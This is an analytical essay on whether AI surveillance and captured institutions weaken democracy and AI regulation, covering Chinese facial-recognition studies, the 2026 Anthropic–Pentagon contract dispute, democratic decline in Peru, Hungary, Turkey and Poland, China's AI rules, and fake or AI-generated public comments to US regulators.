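Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three kinds of records. They identified 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott. They also found 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies among nearly 3 million government contracts. One contract, from 2018, was a police department's order in Heilongjiang province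 for a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Finally, they used software registrations to track what the companies later developed.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by 1 standard deviation (SD), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 SD in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

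The researchers used the weather to separate the two explanations. Rain or thunder can affect whether people gather, but has no obvious effect on what police buy three months later. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find combinations of 18 weather measures that predicted unrest in a prefecture, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. When they looked only at the unrest that these combinations predicted, they found that it also led to more purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 SD for each SD of unrest. The exact size is uncertain because the procedure has a random element. Across 100 repetitions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result without the weather.

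### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so places with more of the technology could have more unrest even if it helps suppress it. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

Facial recognition seems to have made surges of unrest smaller without changing the ordinary level of unrest. When conditions favoured unrest by 1 standard deviation (SD) more than usual, unrest rose by about 0.92 SD in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI. Where the stock was 1 SD above average, unrest rose by about 0.69 SD, a quarter less. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect. Under average conditions, the stock of AI made almost no difference to unrest.

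This is the weaker half of the study. Two of the four versions of the estimate are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Police chose how much AI to buy, whereas the weather varied by chance, so police who bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. The researchers tested several such explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, and accounting for police hiring left the result nearly unchanged. Censorship could also hide unrest from the news reports, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

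The data also can't show why unrest fell. People may have stayed at home because they felt watched, or police may have found the organisers first.

### What the suppliers gained

A police contract gives a facial recognition company money and access to government data, such as street-camera footage, which it can use to train its algorithms. Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Before the contract, the companies' output had not been growing unusually fast.

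Any government contract might help a company grow, so the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other agencies in places with equal unrest. The police contracts led to about ten more products. When the researchers accounted for company and contract size, the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used the weather to identify places with unrest. Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where few companies export. These figures count products and sales abroad, so they are weak evidence of how good the software was.

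### A loop inside an existing autocracy

*AI-tocracy* comes closer than any other study in this field to measuring a two-way loop between a state and AI companies. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI limits later unrest, and the purchases help the companies develop more AI. The study provides evidence for step 1 and part of step 4 of the four-step loop.

However, Beraja and colleagues did not test whether software that grew out of police contracts made later policing more effective. The loop may also weaken over time. If unrest prompts purchases and the purchases reduce unrest, police have less reason to keep buying, unless they start to buy in anticipation of unrest. The researchers also caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability, and that repression is not the main source of its AI innovation.

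Steps 2 and 3 are missing because China was an autocracy long before its police used facial recognition. It had no competitive national elections or independent legislature for AI to weaken, so the study shows a government keeping power it already had. The researchers also did not measure regulation. China actively regulates its AI companies and, as the researchers note, even its most successful entrepreneurs have little protection against the state, so the companies' growth does not show that the state had lost control of them.

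### Exports to weaker democracies

Countries that still hold meaningful elections would be a better test of step 2. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215.

The researchers compared sales of surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. By this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. US exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of political unrest, while their imports of other advanced technologies from China did not rise in those years.

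These purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, which the researchers measured by things like harassment of the opposition and media bias. Step 2 would look like this, but the timing doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A government facing unrest might buy cameras and harass its opponents in the same year, and perhaps it would have harassed them anyway. The study also groups weak democracies with autocracies, so it's unclear how much of the decline happened in countries that started as democracies.

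Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged about 18 deals each to import surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for the other countries. The researchers found no decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought from China. This suggests that surveillance AI does more damage where courts and elections are already weak, though the data end in 2021 and might miss a slower effect.

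### Whether being watched deters lawful speech

Surveillance can weaken public debate without arrests if people avoid lawful speech because they think someone is watching. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* describes how US courts long dismissed this harm as speculative. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the behavioural assumptions behind it "most likely unprovable".

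In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which gave researchers a chance to measure the chilling effect. The legal scholar Jon Penney, who describes the episode in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, used it as a natural experiment. He found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30% after the revelations, according to Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*. Reading these articles was legal, and people are unlikely to plan crimes with an encyclopedia, so many of the readers who stayed away were probably innocent.

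People were not randomly assigned to hear about the surveillance, so other changes in the news could account for some of the fall in page views. Page views also measure only reading, and people who avoid an article on terrorism may still criticise the government or join a march. The news of the surveillance was sudden and heavily publicised, whereas AI surveillance may spread gradually enough for people to get used to it.

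An experiment can deal with the first of these problems. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, in which surveillance led people to censor themselves. As the title indicates, the effect was on informed citizens. If the same holds elsewhere, surveillance would silence the people who could contribute most to a debate on AI rules. But Kazakhstan is an autocracy where people have good reason to fear the state, and survey answers are only a rough guide to what people would say in public.

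### Surveillance and protest in the United States

In *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech*, a June 2026 opinion article, Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that the US government is deliberately creating such fear. They point to militarised raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the arrest and indictment of journalists who reported on protests, and investigations of political opponents. They also accuse the government of increasing its surveillance of critics and protests. According to Citizen Lab's 2026 summary of the article, they believe many younger Americans dislike Trump's second presidency but do not protest because they are afraid.

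The argument is plausible, but it isn't supported by a measured effect comparable to the Wikipedia result. Young people might also stay away from protests because they think marching achieves little. Even if they stay away out of fear, raids and arrests could cause that fear without any AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need data like the Chinese data, with records of which police forces acquired a system and when.

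AI could nevertheless change what surveillance is feasible in a democracy. A government that holds millions of private messages can learn little from most of them if people have to read them. An AI model could read them all and pick out everyone who criticised a particular official. The law would then matter more, because a shortage of staff would no longer limit such searches.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

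In 2026, a legal dispute arose over whether an AI company may refuse to support such surveillance. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

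In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

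The Pentagon says it needs its AI models for all lawful purposes. According to Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), Hegseth's central point is that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service. Anthropic argues that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

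The two sides' terms on surveillance differ only if some mass surveillance of Americans is lawful, or if the government might wrongly believe it is, because "any lawful use" would otherwise already exclude it. The dispute is therefore partly about who decides what is allowed when the law is unclear or permissive.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It blocked the wider measures, which required other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from unrelated business with it.

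On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

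The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### From surveillance to weaker AI rules

To weaken AI regulation, surveillance would have to deter people who help create or enforce the rules. These include organisers who turn public concern into pressure on legislators, journalists who investigate AI companies, employees who report wrongdoing, and officials who decide whether to open a case.

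Surveillance that silences people does more harm when nobody else can act in their place. Suppose that five employees know their company hid a failed safety test, and each has a 30% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 83%. If surveillance makes each of them 30% less likely to do so, roughly the size of the fall in Wikipedia traffic, that chance drops only to 69%. If only one employee knows, it drops from 30% to 21%. Deterring an official is similarly harmful when no colleague can open the investigation instead.

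A government also needs a reason to deter these people in particular. It has a reason if they want to limit its own surveillance, but a much weaker one if they want safety tests for chatbots. An AI company has a more direct reason to stop its employees from talking, and it can monitor their work accounts without the state's help.

None of the studies and cases above shows that surveillance led to a weaker AI rule by deterring people. Beraja and colleagues counted unrest of every kind in China and did not separate out complaints about AI. The journalists Penney and Schneier mention were covering protests.

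The Pentagon dispute comes closest, although the dispute might deter companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the court the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other developers drop their own limits on domestic surveillance as a result, one constraint on the government will disappear without a vote in Congress. That would resemble step 3 in the version of the loop where a government weakens democracy. But the constraint was a contract term, not a law, and the pressure came from the Pentagon's power over its suppliers, which does not depend on AI surveillance.

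Surveillance can also lead courts to tighten the rules on it. In January 2025, according to the Cato Institute, a federal district court became the first to hold that the government ordinarily needs a warrant for "backdoor searches", which look for Americans' messages in data collected for foreign intelligence. The case is now before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, it will restrict such searches whether an analyst or an AI model reads the messages.

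## Countries where democracy declined, and what happened to regulation

Governments were weakening courts, legislatures and the press long before they had useful AI. Their record can show how long such damage lasts (step 2) and whether companies then face weaker rules (step 3), but not whether AI gives anyone the means to start the damage. Peru, Hungary, Turkey and Poland are useful to compare because their outcomes differ. A scandal brought down Peru's government, voters removed the governments of Hungary and Poland, and Turkey's is still in power.

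### The price of each check in Peru

Peru in the 1990s had opposition parties, courts and private television. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all three and kept receipts, contracts and videotapes. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare what he paid between 1998 and 2000 to remove each check on the government.

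| Check | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total | Whom Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes in a Congress of 120 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly estimated | Three of five Supreme Court judges, and some lower judges |
| Television | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

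The most popular channel alone received five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government.

But the prices also reflect how easily Montesinos could replace each seller. He needed only ten of the 69 opposition members of Congress, so he could pass over anyone who asked too much. He paid 12 members to change parties and five to stay in their own parties as informants. Television owners had more bargaining power because, as in Besley and Prat's model, a single hostile channel could expose the whole scheme. If Congress had needed a unanimous vote to pass laws, each member could also have demanded far more.

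McMillan and Zoido also give a reason that doesn't depend on bargaining. As in Acemoglu's protest model, few citizens act against a government unless they expect others to join them. A television broadcast informs people of the offence and lets them know that everyone else has heard about it too.

The way the government fell supports this argument. In September 2000, an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a politician to switch sides. Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers, was the one private channel that Montesinos had not bribed, and it showed the tape repeatedly. Other channels then broadcast it despite his threats, and Fujimori fled to Japan. Montesinos's judges and his majority in Congress did not save the government.

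Controlling the courts had been essential earlier, however. In 1997, Channel 2 reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. Its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government revoked his citizenship, and because foreigners could not own a television channel, a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Without that judge, Montesinos might not have been able to take over a channel he couldn't buy. So the bribes don't show which check a country should protect first.

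### How Fidesz built its advantage in Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. It adopted a new constitution in 2011, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones itself. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges. The European Union's highest court ruled against that change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies.

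Fidesz gained control of the media partly through the state and partly through friendly businesses. It set up a new media authority and appointed its leaders for nine years. In 2018, owners close to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, score each country's democracy from 0 to 1 by combining the judgments of thousands of country experts. Hungary's score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, more than in any other country whose democracy was still declining. The researchers have since 2018 classified Hungary as an autocracy that holds elections.

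On 12 April 2026, Fidesz lost one of those elections. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of 199 seats with 55.3% of the vote, and Fidesz won 52 with 36.7%, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an analysis written for democracy campaigners. The electoral system favours the largest party, which for years had been Fidesz and was now Tisza. In 2022, Fidesz had won 135 seats with 54.1% of the vote.

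Fidesz lost while its media system was "still operating at full capacity", according to *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026). Fidesz also used AI-generated images and videos, including one in which the president of the European Commission telephones Magyar. In Teczár's *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026), Krekó, who directs the research institute Political Capital, says that most voters saw AI-generated content and strongly disapproved of it. Ágnes Urbán, who runs a media monitoring group, says in the same interview that Fidesz used AI too early and too cheaply. One image showed a German politician leading Magyar on a leash.

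This campaign's failure is weak evidence about AI persuasion in general. Fidesz used AI to make crude propaganda that voters could easily recognise, which is very different from a chatbot that answers questions or a feed that quietly favours one party. Fidesz might also have lost by more without its AI videos, though Krekó believes its propaganda had become a source of distrust.

### Why voters turned against Fidesz

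The economy is the simplest explanation for Orbán's defeat. Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) reports that most voters' living standards had been falling since autumn 2022, while Hungary had the highest inflation in the EU from 2023. Demeny and Krekó object that stagnation and corruption were old problems, which the government had successfully blamed on others in three earlier elections. But Fidesz won the last of those elections in April 2022, a few months before living standards began to fall, so the timing fits the economic explanation better than they allow.

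A weak economy doesn't explain why voters united behind one challenger, Péter Magyar. He was a Fidesz insider who broke with the party in 2024, and he could appeal to its voters without asking them to apologise for having supported it. D-Hub reports that he visited more than 700 towns and villages and that his party, Tisza, had more than 2,500 local groups. Demeny and Krekó report that by June 2025 more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz, so Fidesz no longer seemed unbeatable.

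Early vote counts are consistent with local organising having mattered. Political Capital expected Fidesz to receive 2.2 to 2.3 million votes within Hungary, compared with 2.8 million in 2022. Tisza received at least 3.1 million, over a million more than the main opposition alliance won in 2022. Even if every voter Fidesz lost had switched to Tisza, about half of Tisza's gain must have come from others, such as people who had not voted before. Turnout reached a record 79.56%, according to Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* (2026). Anger about the economy could also have raised turnout, so the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

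Magyar also tried to weaken smears in advance by warning supporters what Fidesz was likely to claim about him. Demeny and Krekó think the warnings led voters to treat the attacks as expected claims, not revelations. They also report that the share of Hungarians who saw a threat of war, the main theme of Fidesz's campaign, fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. The warnings may have contributed to that fall, but so may the passage of time. Urbán points out that by 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hungarians could see that Europe did not want to go to war.

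Independent reporting provided some evidence for these warnings. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) describes how financial pressure led many independent outlets to rely on payments from readers, which made them harder for the government to control. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?* credits journalists and whistleblowers with exposing the government's campaign tactics. As in Peru, the government controlled most of what people saw but could not silence every outlet.

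Fidesz's control of information may also have misled its own leaders. Brussels Signal's *What actually happened in the election* (2026) describes how friendly pollsters forecast a Fidesz victory while independent polls showed Tisza ahead. This helps explain why Fidesz kept repeating a message that had stopped working, but not why the message stopped working.

Regulation from outside Hungary helped too. An EU law required more transparency in political advertising, and Meta and Google responded by banning political adverts from their platforms in the EU in autumn 2025. Fidesz had spent more on online advertising than any other party in Europe in 2024, according to Krekó, and Urbán says the ban's importance is "hard to overestimate". Hungary's parliament had not implemented the law, so Hungarian authorities could not have enforced its transparency rules, but the companies' decision still deprived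 Fidesz of a means of persuasion.

Krekó contributed to several of these accounts, so the explanations are not fully independent. Better organisation might not have been enough without a falling standard of living, and voters might have stayed at home if the challenger had been weaker. The election shows that controlling most of the media, even for 16 years, doesn't guarantee victory. But Fidesz won three elections after 2010, and its media advantage may have kept it in power years longer.

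### Removing the challenger in Turkey

A government that expects to lose an election can jail its opponents. Ekrem İmamoğlu, who became mayor of Istanbul in 2019 and is the best-known rival of Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has been in jail since March 2025.

In September 2026, a court sentenced İmamoğlu to two years and one month in prison for insulting another mayor and banned him from politics. Courts had acquitted him twice in the same case, but an appeals court overturned those verdicts on procedural grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case*. On 18 November, another court gave him the same prison term and a new political ban over alleged irregularities at his party's 2023 congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*.

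İmamoğlu can appeal the new ban, and he is also on trial for corruption with about 400 other defendants (Outlook India, *Who Is Ekrem Imamoglu?*, 2026). If a ban becomes final, the city council will choose a new mayor, which could give Erdoğan's supporters control of Istanbul, according to The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026).

Magyar's supporters could turn discontent into votes because he was free to stand. A popular candidate in prison may still inspire protests, but a ban can keep him off the ballot however persuasive he is. Persuasion therefore mattered less in Turkey than control of prosecutors and courts, and the government did not need AI to control them. For the same reason, Hungary's election is only limited evidence about entrenchment. A government may lose its information advantage once voters stop believing it, but if it controls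 the courts, it has another way to stay in power.

### What new governments could repair

Winning an election does not by itself restore institutions that the previous government weakened. When Tisza won, Fidesz appointees still held senior positions in the courts, the prosecution service, the media authority, the State Audit Office and the competition authority. Political Capital warned that their refusal to resign could lead to a long constitutional dispute.

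Tisza's two-thirds majority let it change the constitution and avoid much of that obstruction. Within about 100 days of the election, according to D-Hub, Hungary had a new president, a reshaped Constitutional Court and an agency for recovering public assets. The government was also restructuring public broadcasting and had opened a way to recover €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds.

The same majority could let Tisza entrench itself. Political Capital argues that real change requires putting independent people in charge of these institutions, not new loyalists. Tisza has promised a new constitution after 12 to 18 months of drafting, with public participation and a referendum. New rules that make it easier for a future opposition to win or for a court to block the government would be better evidence of recovery than how quickly Fidesz's appointees leave.

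Poland's new government had much less power to make changes. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in 2015, took control of public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, then lost its majority in 2023. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the tribunal obstructed Prime Minister Donald Tusk's attempts to remove politics from the media. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his veto and the tribunal to resist reform of the tribunal. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, also won office with PiS's support, and Tusk's coalition lacks the votes to override a veto.

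Poland's score on the democracy index has risen by 0.23 since 2022, but Nord and colleagues find that it remains below its 2015 level. PiS therefore kept some influence over policy after losing an election. If loyalists ran an AI regulator under similar protections, a new parliament could pass a strict law and still struggle to get it enforced.

### How often countries recover

Estimates of how often democratic decline is temporary vary widely because researchers count different things. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) includes every substantial decline, even in countries that were not democratic beforehand. The V-Dem Institute's *U-turns* (2025) focuses on declines that began in democracies. Bianchi and colleagues study how long the recovery lasted in countries that lost democracy and regained it.

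| Period | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Last 30 years | 73% of all declines were later reversed | Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues |
| Since 1994 | Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 declines that began in democracies and have a known outcome | V-Dem Institute |
| Since 1994 | After 54% of those breakdowns, the country soon became democratic again | V-Dem Institute |
| Since 1994 | Nearly 90% of countries that regained democracy did not keep their recovered level for five years | Bianchi and colleagues |

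The 73% figure is too optimistic for democracies. Bianchi and colleagues note that in 36 of the 68 reversals between 1900 and 2022, the country was undemocratic both when the reversal started and when it ended. The figures for democracies imply that about six in ten democracies that began to decline either avoided a breakdown or soon recovered from one.

The 90% figure may sound worse than it is, because a country can lose part of its recovery and still be a democracy. The figure doesn't apply to Poland, where democracy weakened but never broke down. Hungary did become an autocracy, so the figure suggests that a recovery there may not last. Only Mali and Malawi kept their recovered level of democracy for five years, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth.

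Recovery becomes harder the longer a decline lasts. In successful cases, the decline usually stopped within about four years of starting and began to reverse within about six, roughly one electoral cycle. Before Hungary's election, the V-Dem Institute found that no democracy had returned to its previous level after a breakdown if the decline had lasted more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary's decline lasted 16 years. Tisza's victory shows that voters can remove a government after that long, but it is too early to know whether the country can recover fully.

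Strong courts seem to help democracies survive. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) finds that only 23% of democracies in decline since 1900 avoided a breakdown, and that those with stronger courts were more likely to do so. This appears to conflict with the evidence from Peru, where the government paid larger bribes to television channels than to judges. But courts can stop a government from taking over the media, and if the government captures the courts, a free channel can still expose it.

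These rates are weak evidence about companies, because almost all the declines involved governments or armed forces. Even a temporary decline could leave AI rules unenforced for a long time, since PiS governed for eight years and Fidesz for 16.

### Whether companies face weaker rules

If step 3 is right, agencies should become less able or less willing to constrain powerful companies as democracy declines. Nord and colleagues provide an indirect test by counting how many of the 44 countries where democracy is declining have become substantially worse on particular measures since the decline began.

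| Measure | Countries where it worsened |
|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society organisations | 30 |
| Impartial public administration | 21 |
| Investigation of the government by the legislature | 20 |
| Clear laws with predictable enforcement | 18 |

Public administration became less impartial in just under half of the 44 countries where democracy declined, so democratic decline does not always damage the agencies that enforce rules. The damage may come later, since governments often attack the media first and ten of the declines appeared in the data only in 2025. More impartial administration was one of the most common gains where democracy was improving, occurring in 12 of 18 countries.

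This pattern is consistent with step 3 but doesn't establish it. The measures come from expert ratings, and an expert who thinks a government is becoming authoritarian may also rate its civil servants more harshly. The measures also don't separate how large companies are treated from how ordinary citizens are treated. A better test would compare the inspections, fines and court cases that the same companies faced before and after a decline.

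A company could benefit from captured institutions without changing the law if Montesinos could change how a court or tax office applied it. He assured the owner of Lucchetti, a Chilean pasta company, of a favourable ruling in a dispute over a factory. He also persuaded a bank to refinance the debts of two television channels and, in return, solved a tax problem for the bank's managing director. McMillan and Zoido describe these deals as part of a wider exchange of favours.

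In Hungary in 2018, media owners friendly to the government gave their outlets to one foundation. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. The exemption helped allied owners and protected the government's influence over the news, so steps 2 and 3 reinforced each other. However, the companies were publishers and broadcasters, and the process did not depend on AI.

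But weaker institutions can also lead to stricter enforcement against a government's critics. Ivcher lost his channel under a real rule about foreign ownership. Suppose that companies that support the government and companies that criticise it commit the same number of violations. An independent agency penalises 40% of each group's violations. After the government takes it over, the agency penalises 70% of the critics' violations and 10% of the supporters'. The overall rate is still 40%, so a count of penalties would show no change, even though the agency now rarely penalises the government's supporters.

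How democratic decline affects an AI developer probably depends on the developer's relationship with the government. A friendly developer could gain contracts and light supervision, while a critical one could face investigations. Developers would then have a reason to support the government even if they didn't want weaker rules for the industry.

### China's AI rules

China shows that a country doesn't need democracy to regulate AI companies closely. Since 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, companies have also had to register generative AI services that could do so and complete a security assessment for them. Providers have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

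Some of these rules protect the public. The 2022 rules restrict price discrimination by algorithm, require delivery platforms to consider workers' pay and rest, and let people switch off personalised recommendations. Other rules mainly protect the government. The 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that encourages people to overthrow the state.

The same AI rule can serve different purposes, depending on who can use it. A requirement to label AI-generated videos protects people from fraud in any country. If courts and journalists are independent, they can also use it to expose a fake video made by the governing party. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also an office of the Communist Party, so citizens have no independent regulator to turn to if the party breaks the rule.

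China's AI rules also place few limits on the state's own power. The 2023 rules cover generative AI services offered to the public, but not the facial recognition that police use to watch crowds. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts have helped the companies that supply this technology grow. The state can therefore control chatbots strictly while supporting AI surveillance.

China's AI rules are a strong counterexample to the claim that regulating AI requires democracy. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a democracy declines, because China did not lose democratic institutions before adopting them. A declining democracy might keep or even strengthen its control over AI companies while removing the public's power to decide what that control is for.

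Rules that protect both the public and the government would be most likely to survive. A government that no longer answers to voters still has reason to stop chatbots from helping people build biological weapons. It has much less reason to keep limits on police surveillance, or to let outsiders check whether a friendly company's chatbot favours the governing party.

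## Cases of overloaded and dependent public agencies

A regulator can lose the capacity to do its job even if elections stay free and no government sets out to weaken it. Its staff may receive more public comments than they can read, lack the expertise to judge them, or depend on the companies they oversee. The best-documented cases of overload concern rules on internet providers and gas heaters. These cases show what might happen to an AI regulator, but not whether AI developers would gain from the overload.

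### Fake comments before chatbots

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million fake comments for repealing net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents per comment. According to internal documents, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". Their contractors put real people's names and addresses on the comments, and one contractor took them from a data breach. Another company wrote more than a million comments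 with a text-generation program, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. The New York attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

A 19-year-old in California also submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and unidentified senders added 1.6 million. Fake comments against repeal outnumbered those for it by about 9.3 million to 8.5 million, but the FCC still repealed the rules. The number of comments probably didn't decide the outcome, though the fake ones made it harder to tell what the public wanted.

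A flood of this size is also very unusual. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies over ten years, and attributes about 25 million of them to the net neutrality proceeding alone.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick was hired by Matt Klink, a consultant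 and partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the local gas utility. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

It is disputed whether AI wrote the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency reached no definite conclusion.

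It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and received five replies. Two people confirmed they had written, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people. If about 4% of those people had agreed to send an email, it could have reached 20,000 without faking any.

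Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he had an interest in taking credit. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, many residents who worried about the cost, and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so a small influence could have been enough. But neither Klink nor the insiders identified a member whose vote the emails had changed.

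The board sent the rules back to a committee, so the campaign may only have delayed them. Even a delay matters, because the agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths over several decades.

A campaign can also influence a local agency with far fewer messages. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against a similar rule on water heaters, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten people whose names appeared on letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. The agency's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Eighty-five letters are too few to overload an agency, but they can look like widespread local anger to officials who rarely hear from residents. The danger here was impersonation,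 which hiring more people to read the letters wouldn't have prevented.

### How cheap comments use up an agency's time

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, says in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that overload starts with the legal duty to consider comments, because someone has to process and read each one. Courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments.

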